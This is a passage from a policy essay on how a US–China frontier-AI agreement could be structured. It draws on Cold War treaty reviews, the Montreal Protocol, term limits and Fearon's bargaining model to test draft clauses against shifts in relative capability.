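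That was no longer true in the 1980s. Under the treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Five years of complaints in the commission and elsewhere did not resolve the dispute. The commission could not impose penalties, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) points out, but it kept the two sides talking when other diplomacy failed. Duffy and Loukiantzev judge that it resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile.

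The commission had a broader mandate than the later US–Russian groups on strategic stability. It could consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals to amend the treaty. Yet the Reagan administration did not seek the commission's agreement before announcing a looser reading of the treaty in 1985. So a standing body can keep an agreement's details up to date, but it can't stop a government from abandoning a shared interpretation.

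### Power to interpret, adjust and amend

Drafters can give a joint body different powers over different parts of the text. The table gives examples for an AI agreement.

| Power | Example | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | whether an AI agent that enters a public server without permission has caused an "incident" | the standing body, by agreement | it publishes the interpretation in both languages |
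| Adjust a number | lower a training threshold from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP | the standing body, by agreement | no more than a threefold change in a year |
| Amend | extend reporting duties from civilian to military systems | both governments | each follows its own approval procedure |

The Montreal Protocol shows how useful it can be to let members adjust a treaty without asking national legislatures to ratify the change. Its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds all of them six months after formal notice. In 1987 industrialised countries promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical, however, requires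 an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

The majority vote would not help Washington and Beijing, since neither can outvote the other, but not having to ratify each change would. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration treated the 1997 limits on theatre missile defences as treaty amendments, so the limits stalled without the Senate's approval. If the treaty had allowed the commission to adjust such limits within set bounds, the Senate would have had to debate that power only once.

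Ozone was also an easier subject. Companies were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, so governments could tighten the schedule at a bearable cost, and no member gained a military advantage by falling behind on its cuts. Finke adds that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Washington and Beijing would therefore need to adjust numbers more often than the ozone treaty's members did, though they trust each other less.

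### When the parties can't agree

The default is what applies if a review fails, and a government that likes it can simply wait.

| Agreement | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | the old ratios stay until at least the end of 1936 | Japan ended the treaty at the first opportunity |
| Coffee Agreement | the agreement ends | members revised the quotas three times, then let them lapse in 1989 |
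| ABM Treaty | the old limits stay, with no end date | the United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol | the existing schedule of cuts continues | members have tightened it repeatedly |

The naval treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60 per cent as much. Many Japanese officers had wanted 70 per cent. The main review came early, at a 1930 London conference, where the naval powers extended their pause in battleship building and limited smaller warships. Japan got close to 70 per cent overall in those smaller categories, but by 1934 it wanted equality. Britain and the United States refused and had little reason to compromise, because the old ratios would continue if the talks failed. Japan could change its share only by ending the treaty, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice.

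Finke considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful, and it held back a battleship race for about fourteen years. But its drafters fixed the 1922 balance of naval power as a ratio, and Japan could not revise the ratio without the consent of the countries that benefited from it.

An AI agreement that caps training runs could include a default that neither side would want to keep for long. For example, the cap could start at 10^26 FLOP and fall by two-thirds each year unless both governments agree otherwise. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap still allows roughly the same capability. A government that wanted to train more capable models would have to negotiate a higher cap, whereas under a fixed cap it could wait for better algorithms. If efficiency improved more slowly, the cap would become stricter than intended, and both governments would have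 a reason to renegotiate.

### Why a term limit can prolong cooperation

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that under uncertainty a promise with an end date can be more credible than a permanent one. If a government can't tell who will gain from an agreement in ten years, it may refuse to sign for ten years or break its word when the gains shift. It can more safely promise to keep unfavourable terms for two or three years.

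Suppose a rising country gains 10 units a year from an AI agreement. It loses 4 units to the agreement's cap in the first year, and that loss grows by 3 each year because the country could do more and more without the cap. Its net gain is 6 in the first year, 3 in the second and zero in the third, followed by net losses of 3, 6 and 9. Breaking the agreement would lose it trust worth 15 units. If the agreement has no end date, the country can see after three years that it would lose 18 by staying for another three, so it leaves. If the agreement ends after five years, the country would lose only 9 by staying to the end, so it waits and negotiates new terms.

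The Coffee Agreement worked similarly. Exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price, and importing countries helped enforce them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted flexibility. Koremenos (2002) thinks the fight over shares would have been intractable without an end date. Members changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. An end date probably helped bring in the United States too, because Washington disliked cartels but feared that falling coffee prices would destabilise Latin America during the Cold War. Koremenos's *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* uses coffee to illustrate a general theory of how governments can set terms and renegotiation dates when they expect their relative power to change.

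Scholars disagree about how well the arrangement ended. Koremenos compares the cartel to a medical treatment that stops once the patient has recovered, since prices had stabilised and Latin American economies had diversified. But Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, calculates that the agreement had raised prices by 75 per cent above the level expected under ordinary competition among exporters, and that its lapse in 1989 explains four-fifths of the price fall that followed. For many growers the problem had not gone away. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, conclude that the agreement did adapt but failed because its membership was incomplete and its members' aims conflicted. A US–China AI agreement would also have incomplete membership, and renewing it could not prevent a third country from training a model above the cap.

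Governments often limit how long their agreements last. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements that Koremenos sampled have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones. Across the whole sample, 70 per cent have withdrawal clauses and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a member suspend a duty without leaving (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*). Only 13 of the 234 agreements have none of these forms of flexibility. End dates are more common when governments are averse to risk and less common when renegotiating is costly (Koremenos 2005, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*).

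These statistics show what governments choose, but they don't directly show that agreements with end dates keep countries cooperating for longer. The evidence for that comes mainly from cases such as coffee. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) shows in a formal model that renegotiation is less valuable when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If chip shortages, new algorithms and export controls all affect the gap between American and Chinese models, a two-year term may not be long enough to tell what the agreement itself has done.

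### Notice before leaving

Members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time. But a government that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must protect existing investments for another 20 years, according to Huikuri (2023). Arms-control treaties fall in between, with six months' notice required under the ABM Treaty and three under New START.

An exit clause can attract members by letting them leave if circumstances change, while a long notice period discourages sudden exits for short-term gain. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out both arguments. Notice can also give a government time to change its mind. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. The country rejoined under President Joe Biden after 107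 days.

Notice did not have this effect for the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and the United States left exactly six months later. The treaty also required the withdrawing side to give its reasons, but the other side had no power to reject them.

Both sides can also use the notice period to prepare. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the naval treaty allowed. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The two years' notice gave each country time to respond, but it also gave them a date when they could start building.

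### Finke's proposal and the AI calendar

Under Finke's 2026 proposal, the NATO countries and China would accept a cap on training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which members could raise the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not do so within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

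Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed themselves to research before agreeing on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, so the restrictions would start at once and members would postpone only the decision on when to relax them. Finke wants governments to approve the conditions for relaxing the restrictions because an independent body might make those conditions too loose or too strict, though a chosen subset of members could decide if unanimity looked unlikely.

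This sensibly avoids asking governments to define "safe enough" before anyone knows how. The weak point is the end of the term, when any member could let the cap expire by refusing an extension. The country with the most computing power would gain the most from that. Finke also warns that developers who expect the cap to lapse could spend the final years preparing to race.

Five years is long by AI standards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement, and the successor, Fable 5.2, five months later on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Finke cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. The table compares these times with three review intervals. The last column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient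 each year.

| Review interval | Releases at one every five months | Four-month data-centre builds | Twelve-month builds | Growth in what a fixed compute cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 12 | 15 | 5 | 243-fold |
| One year | 2 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 3-fold |
| Six months | about 1 | 1 to 2 | none finished | 1.7-fold |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP left unchanged for five years would end up allowing models that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at signing. A review at that point would be too late to preserve the original limit. The release interval is based on a single company and the efficiency figure on past data, but even if progress were half as fast, the numbers would need revising several times within the term.

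Six-monthly reviews would have the opposite problem of picking up a lot of noise. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, five months of progress amount to about 6 points. If that progress arrived in one American release, the measured lead would grow by about 6 points overnight. The whole lead is only about 8 points, so a government could make it look large or small by choosing when to measure it. An average of monthly readings over the period would be much harder to manipulate.

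A reasonable combination is a technical meeting every six months, a political review every year and a renewable term of about three years. The technical body would collect the readings and adjust numbers within its bounds. The political review would handle disputes over meaning and changes too large for the technical body. Three years is long enough for both governments to learn from several model generations, but short enough that the weaker one isn't stuck with terms that reflect an outdated balance of power. The schedule depends on the technical body's power to adjust numbers. Without it, each annual review could produce a new proposal while legislators were still debating the last one, leaving the old figure in force.

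Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal also needs changing for a two-country agreement. It is shorter than most in one sample of 86 agreements. Finke chose it so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country that hadn't signed began building enough computing power to catch up.

The more likely danger between Washington and Beijing is that one leaves the agreement to race the other. A cap on training runs doesn't stop either from building data centres, so the departing country could finish a gigawatt-scale site before giving notice and start training when the four-month notice period ended. If the other country needed twelve months after notice to build a similar site, it would be exposed for eight months. Twelve months' notice would close that gap, but a government that felt seriously threatened might then break the agreement rather than wait. A compromise is to require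 twelve months' notice for ordinary exits and four when a country outside the agreement has made a documented breakthrough. The incident channel should continue after either kind of exit, since both governments would need it most during a race.

### A record that can reveal drift

Washington and Moscow had several chances to notice that they no longer meant the same thing by "strategic stability", but neither was required to compare interpretations. A review can make that comparison routine if officials record the same things each time.

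| What to record | How to record it | Possible sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of key terms | each side writes its definitions before seeing the other's | a definition gains a new subject or loses a limit |
| Standard cases | each side says whether the same ten imaginary events are "incidents" | the two sides agree on fewer cases |
| Thresholds | the number, its date and what capability it marked when set | models below it can now do what it was meant to catch |
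| Relative capability | the lead in months and in points, with the models and dates used | one side wants to change the unit or the models compared |
| National documents | new laws, military doctrines and official translations that use the terms | a term disappears or its scope changes |
| Unilateral statements | each side's declared readings, with the parts the other rejects | officials cite a rejected reading as if both had agreed to it |
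| Conditions | anything either side has said its cooperation depends on | the list grows, or a condition has no clear way to satisfy it |
| Use of the channel | reports, replies and incidents that came to light another way | reports fall while known incidents rise |

The standard cases would probably reveal the most, because two governments can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. One case might describe a model that enters a foreign health service's network but takes no records. Another might describe a defensive system that shuts down a foreign server after mistaking ordinary traffic for an attack. If the two sides answered yes or no at random, they would agree on about five cases in ten, so agreement on six would show very little shared understanding. Officials should keep the ten cases unchanged and add new ones separately so that they can compare scores over time.

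They should also compare each record with both the previous year's and the one from the signing. If agreement fell from ten cases to nine, then eight, then seven, each annual change would look minor, but comparison with the first record would show that the parties now disagreed on three cases in ten. When a difference appears, the officials can correct the text, mark the term as disputed or replace it with two terms. They may do none of these, but the record makes it hard for either government to claim later that nothing had changed.

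### When a review becomes an occasion for threats

A fixed review date lets each government demand something by a known time. On 8 August 1988, about two weeks before the third ABM Treaty review, the Reagan administration announced that the president would decide on "next steps" over the Krasnoyarsk radar after hearing Moscow's case at the review. It had also asked the Pentagon to prepare possible responses, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

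Reagan secretly instructed the American delegation to fulfill the legal duty to hold a review, state its complaints without negotiating over them, and refuse any joint statement unless Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Directive 312*).

The Soviet delegation also came to bargain. In public it insisted that the radar tracked objects in space, but it offered to dismantle the equipment if Washington would observe the treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972", according to the *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988). That condition would have ruled out the Reagan administration's looser reading. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted in private that the radar was in the wrong place and suggested that Moscow might destroy it.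 He expected a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty in return.

The review ended on 31 August without a joint text. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty. The next day the Soviet Union accused the United States of violating the treaty with its radars in Greenland and Britain.

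In 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions and admitted that it had broken the treaty. American pressure may have brought this about, though Gorbachev also had wider reasons to improve relations. The review did not restore a shared understanding of the treaty. Each government published its own account, and neither had to sign a list of what they still agreed on.

The drafters of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by having accusations of cheating sent to the standing body throughout the year, so that they don't pile up before the annual review. They could also require a joint record after every review, even if it only listed disagreements. Under that rule, the American delegation of 1988 would have breached its legal duty by refusing every joint text.

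Officials should hold the AI review on its own fixed date, separate from any summit. In September 2026 China threatened to cancel a summit over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a threat like that would also put the review at risk if it were part of the summit. The drafters should also avoid end dates that fall during a change of government. A two-year agreement that began in January 2027 would expire in the month a new American president took office, when Washington would be least ready to negotiate and Beijing could demand the most in return for a short extension. If either government fails to attend a review, the other should publish its half of the record, and the agreed default should apply.

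## Testing a draft against changes in relative power

Reviews, default rules and notice periods work only while both governments want to keep the agreement. A large enough change in relative capability can make one or both want to leave, and no wording will change that. Drafters can still estimate how large a change the agreement could survive and what each government would do after a larger one. The usual starting point for these estimates is a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995.

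### How much change a fixed bargain can absorb

Two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as territory, influence or the right to set the rules for a technology. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses c whoever wins. On average, A gets p − c from a fight and B gets 1 − p − c.

Suppose A and B have agreed that A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A has no reason to fight if x is at least p − c. B has no reason to fight if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c, which means x is at most p + c. Any x between p − c and p + c therefore satisfies both. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists because fighting destroys value that the two sides could have shared.

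If c is 0.1, an equal split satisfies both sides while p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Once p reaches 0.7, A can expect 0.6 from a fight and will no longer settle for 0.5. B can expect only 0.2, so both sides would prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to fighting. They can still agree if they renegotiate before A acts.

The higher the cost of fighting, the further relative power can shift before a split stops holding. A war between nuclear powers could cost each more than it could hope to gain. With c at 0.5, an equal split would hold whatever the value of p. But a government could sabotage a rival's data centre, or abandon an agreement and race, at a far lower cost. With c at 0.02, the same split holds only while p is between 0.48 and 0.52. An AI stability concept could therefore help prevent a war but do little to prevent sabotage. AI that weakened a rival's nuclear deterrent would be doubly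 dangerous, because it would raise the leader's chance of winning and lower its cost of fighting.

### Why a rising power's promise is hard to believe

Now the two sides divide the same value in each of two rounds, with c still at 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.3 in round one, and both sides know it will be 0.8 in round two. If B attacks in round one, the winner keeps everything in both rounds, and each side loses c to fighting in each round. B can expect 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 1.2.

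If B waits, A can give it at most the whole value, 1, in round one. In round two A can dictate terms, so it will leave B only what B could get by fighting, which is 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 to B, while attacking now is worth 1.2, so B attacks even if A offers it everything in round one. More generally, waiting is worth at most 1.9 − p, where p is A's chance of winning in round two, so B attacks whenever it expects p to exceed 0.7.

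Both sides would do better than war if A kept a promise to leave B 0.25 in round two. B would get 1.25 in total, and A would get 0.75 instead of the 0.4 it would get if B attacked at the start. A would gladly make this promise in round one but would have no reason to keep it in round two. Fearon emphasises that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. B knows that A will also want to avoid a war.

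The 0.7 threshold assumes, among other things, that both sides know p, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they value the two rounds equally. The table shows how the threshold moves when one of the other assumptions changes.

| Assumption | B attacks if A's chance in round two will exceed |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.7 |
| Each side pays the cost of fighting once, not in both rounds | 0.6 |
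| In round two, the sides split what they save by not fighting | 0.8 |
| In round two, B gets the best terms that A would accept without fighting | 0.9 |

The agreement's text could matter in the last two rows. No agreement can hold A to less than it would get by fighting, but a rule that both sides respect could settle where the terms fall within the bargaining range. For example, a default that kept the existing terms in force for a year after a failed review would deny A some of the advantage of its new strength. This would move the threshold at which B attacks, but B would still attack under the rule most generous to it if A's chance of winning were going to reach 0.95.

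*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition for fighting when two sides bargain repeatedly and care about the future. They fight if power shifts between one round and the next by more than they save by not fighting, which is 0.2 a round in this example. The side about to grow stronger can credibly promise the other only what is left after taking what it could get by fighting, and a large shift leaves too little to prevent a fight.

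Fearon illustrates this with Russia in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wished to promise that it wouldn't press too hard in the Balkans. Nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so it was hardly worth making. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

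### Slowing the shift

The speed of a shift can matter as much as its size. Suppose the rivalry lasts six rounds and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8. It could rise in one jump after round one, or by 0.1 each round. The table shows what B can expect over all six rounds.

| How A's chance rises | B attacks at once | B waits and gets only its fighting value from round two | B waits and gets the best terms A would accept |
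|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Steps of 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

After a jump in relative power, B does better to attack, whether A takes all it can or the agreement secures B good terms. With gradual steps, B still does slightly better to attack if A takes all it can, but does better to wait if the agreement secures it good terms. One schedule that would work gives A nothing in the first two rounds, then 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At every point, A does at least as well by keeping to this schedule as by fighting.

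Governments have bargained over the size and speed of a power shift before. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances so rarely provoke a preventive attack, even though they can shift the balance of power significantly and take time to put into effect, which gives the target a chance to strike first. Their example is German unification in 1990, which brought former East German territory into NATO. Moscow accepted this after receiving substantial loans, which compensated it in advance. The agreement also gave Soviet forces time to withdraw, and it limited NATO troop numbers, which kept the shift small enough for compensation to work.

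An AI agreement would have trouble slowing research that neither side can fully observe, but it could more easily slow the conversion of research into military power. For example, each side could promise six months' notice before connecting a new class of model to its missile defences or to the forces that track submarines. Advance notice would work less well for cyber operations, because a government can put new software into use within hours.

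The stronger side can also share the source of its strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes accepted territorial gains by others in return for gains of their own, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war. If A gave B enough chips or access to models to keep A's chance in round two at 0.65, waiting would be worth 1.25 to B, and B would not attack. But A can't easily take such help back. Powell discusses concessions of territory such as the Golan Heights, which can suddenly strengthen whoever receives them. If a shipment of chips could have the same effect, A would fear B's next demand.

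Even a steady balance can become intolerable if it costs too much to maintain. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that if the expense continued indefinitely "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each spends 0.15 a round to keep up with the other. An equal split then leaves each with 0.35, while a fight that ended the rivalry would be worth 0.4 to each. If a cap on training runs cut that spending to 0.05, peace would be worth 0.45, more than fighting. This argument for arms-race stability doesn't depend on any change in relative power.

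### First strikes and hidden strength

So far A's chance of winning has been the same whoever attacks. If striking first helps, the bargaining range narrows and can disappear, even between equals. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.35 if it waits for B to attack. With c at 0.1, A needs a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking. B is in the same position, so together they need 1.1 and no division satisfies both. This is a failure of crisis stability, and it would arise if AI tools could disable a command network not yet on alert.

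Disagreement about relative strength can also prevent a deal. Suppose A's chance has risen to 0.8, but B still believes it is 0.5. A wants at least 0.7, and B will concede at most 0.6. If B knew the truth, it would concede up to 0.9, and the two could settle.

A can't always solve this by telling B. Weak governments also have reason to claim they are strong, so B may not believe it. Proving the claim can weaken A's advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russian view by explaining how it planned to win, because the explanation would have helped Russia prepare. Similarly, a government with a new way into its rival's networks can't convincingly demonstrate it without showing the rival what to repair.

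Better information is usually worth having, but it doesn't always lead to agreement. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A review that reveals exactly what the other side wants could likewise convince a government that no acceptable terms exist.

### What happened to alliances and ceasefires

There are no AI agreements to study through changes in power. Military alliances are the best-studied substitute. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that governments kept their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. Governments were more likely to violate a commitment if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed it.

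In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. The table shows how they ended.

| Ending | Share of alliances |
|---|---|
| A member violated the agreement | 34% |
| The members replaced it with an agreement that had different obligations | 25% |
| It had served its purpose and the members let it expire | 16% |
| An outside power conquered a member | 11% |

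The first two rows show the early endings that members chose. Members broke about four alliances for every three they renegotiated. Early endings were more likely when a member's international power or political system had changed, when the outside threat had fallen, or when a member had found a new ally.

Leeds and Savun expected growing strength to endanger an alliance as much as growing weakness, because a weaker ally is less useful and a stronger one may value its independence more than the help. They compared each member's power with its level when the alliance began, whereas earlier studies measured changes within five-year periods. Their approach is another reason for AI negotiators to compare each measurement of the lead with the one at signing, as well as with the previous year's.

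Leeds and Savun found that alliances with an end date were easier to renegotiate, which fits Koremenos's argument for term limits. They also found that democracies were less likely to break their commitments. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, disputes the finding about democracies and attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege. If that is right, the drafter of an AI agreement should worry less about the two political systems than about what each government could gain by cheating.

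The figures also depend on what researchers count. Later studies report much lower rates of fulfilment, and one found that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, considers this hard to reconcile with the survival of most American alliances and questions the assumptions behind such studies. The 75 per cent figure is therefore better used as evidence that governments often keep burdensome promises than as a forecast for any particular agreement.

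Ceasefires are a closer comparison for an agreement between rivals because the parties are enemies. In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) tested whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts. Former enemies might sign strong agreements only where peace was likely anyway, so Fortna allowed for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements still lasted longer. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions were among the terms that helped.

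That result supports a standing body for an AI agreement. However, it is an average across ceasefires, so it doesn't show whether the same terms would hold if one side later became much stronger. In the model, a demilitarised zone works mainly by reducing the advantage of striking first, and a joint commission works mainly by correcting false beliefs about the other side, but neither stops a rising power from demanding a larger share.

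Alliances and ceasefires are both imperfect comparisons. Allies usually have a common enemy and want each other to be strong, so a member that grows stronger may leave the alliance but seldom threatens its partner, whereas a rival's growth is itself the threat. The parties to a ceasefire have just fought and learned a good deal about each other's strength, but Washington and Beijing have had no such recent test. Inspectors can also see whether a tank has entered a demilitarised zone, while a laboratory may train a stronger model without anyone outside knowing.

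The evidence on preventive war is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. However, Benson and Smith surveyed wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence of attacks meant to forestall an alliance. They argue this is partly because the shifts most worth preventing are often too fast to prevent. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

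The LessWrong essay *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* takes the contrary view of AI. It applies Fearon's model and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligence. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will behave like earlier sources of power. An economy growing 3 percentage points faster than its rival's takes more than two decades to double its relative size. If automated research let one country pull far ahead within months, the historical rarity of such shifts would be little reassurance. But if the gains first had to pass through factories, training and military organisations, the shift would look more like those that governments have managed before.

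### Four drafts under three changes in the lead

A drafter can apply the same reasoning to particular clauses. Take four versions of an agreement to limit frontier AI:

- **Tight definition:** "Neither Party shall train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP."
- **Open wording:** "Neither Party shall seek a destabilising advantage in AI."
- **Linkage:** The same cap of 10^26 FLOP, which applies only while the leading country sells the other an agreed number of advanced chips.
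- **Review:** The same cap, with a yearly review, a technical body that can adjust the number and a three-year term.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when the parties sign, in line with one recent estimate. In the first scenario, the lead halves to three and a half months. In the second, it doubles to fourteen. In the third, one side makes a sudden advance inside a closed laboratory and the other finds out six months later.

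The bargaining model gives a rough idea of the strain in each case, but it needs a link between months of lead and the chance of prevailing. Nobody has measured that link, so the figures here are only illustrative. If equal AI capability gives each side a chance of 0.5, and each seven months of lead adds 0.1 to the leader's chance, the American chance at signing is 0.6. If the agreement gives the United States 0.6 of the value and c is 0.1, the terms hold for any American chance between 0.5 and 0.7.

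Halving the lead reduces the chance to 0.55, well inside the range. Doubling it raises the chance to 0.7, at which point Washington would be indifferent between staying and leaving. A sudden jump to a 28-month lead raises the chance to 0.9. Washington would then want at least 0.8, while Beijing, still believing that the chance was 0.6, would offer at most 0.7.

| Draft | Lead halves | Lead doubles | Sudden jump, seen late |
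|---|---|---|---|
| Tight definition | **Holds.** Each side can still check its own training runs, though the leader may want a new limit. | **Holds in words only.** Better algorithms can widen the gap without anyone crossing the cap. | **Gives no warning** if the jump came from algorithms. If it came from a forbidden training run, the number makes the breach provable. |
| Open wording | **Drifts.** The leader can start to describe its rival's progress as destabilising. | **Fails.** The leader gains most from a loose reading, and its rival has nothing specific to cite. | **Fails.** Each side can call its own conduct permitted and the other's a betrayal. |
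| Linkage | **Weakens.** The trailing country needs the leader's chips less, so it has less reason to keep the cap. | **Strained.** The trailing country needs the chips more, but the leader cares less about its rival's training runs and may stop selling. | **Fails quickly.** Either side can end the bargain as soon as the jump becomes known. |
| Review | **Holds.** Officials can adjust the terms before either side prefers to leave. | **Holds on new terms** if the leader still wants an agreement. Otherwise it lets the term run out. | **Too slow** if the next meeting is months away, but it provides somewhere to renegotiate afterwards. |

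The tight definition and the review fail in different ways, so they work better together. Review can correct a number that no longer covers dangerous models, and with a number the reviewers have something definite to discuss. Even together, they can't make the leader accept a bad bargain. When the lead doubles, the trailing country will probably get worse terms at the next review than it had at signing. Its officials would find those terms easier to accept if they had agreed in advance on how far the terms could move in one year, as in the six-round example.

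The effects of linkage are the hardest to predict because they depend on who needs the linked good. If the trailing country supplies the rare earths instead, its position improves when the lead doubles, as long as the leader still has no other supplier. Drafters should repeat the test for each link rather than assume that a clause that binds the weaker side today will still bind it later.

Open wording does worst in the table partly because a "destabilising advantage" is worth fighting over in every scenario. Open terms can work for minor malfunctions, where less is at stake.

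The sudden jump could come from the country that is behind. If China secretly overtook the United States, Washington might keep refusing concessions because it still believed it was ahead. Its position would resemble Russia's in 1904. A limit written for "the leading country" would also bind the wrong government until somebody discovered the change.

If B learns late that A has jumped ahead, an attack can no longer prevent the shift, so the preventive motive is weaker. But the two will have bargained on false assumptions for six months, and B may have rejected terms it would have accepted had it known. Early discovery leaves time for both bargaining and sabotage. An agreement that improves monitoring should therefore include a procedure for responding to the warning, such as an emergency meeting within days and a pause before either side deploys the new system.

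Inspecting chips would reveal only some jumps in relative power. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of about one in every thousand secure AI chips to look for tampering. The chance of finding at least one altered chip would be under 10 per cent if someone had altered 100 chips, 63 per cent for 1,000, and about 95 per cent for 3,000. Such inspections could expose a large hidden cluster built from tampered chips, but they would not detect a better algorithm running on legal chips.

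An incident channel fits the model differently because one side's gain from a warning about a runaway system is not the other's loss. Suppose the channel is worth 0.05 a round to each side and would close if the wider agreement ended. With c at 0.1, an equal split would hold for p between 0.35 and 0.65, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 without the channel. This wider range is a reason to make the channel depend on the agreement.

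A channel that stays open in any dispute, as it should between nuclear powers, gives neither side an extra reason to keep the cap. The drafters would have to supply that reason with a benefit that both sides could safely lose, such as shared methods for testing models.
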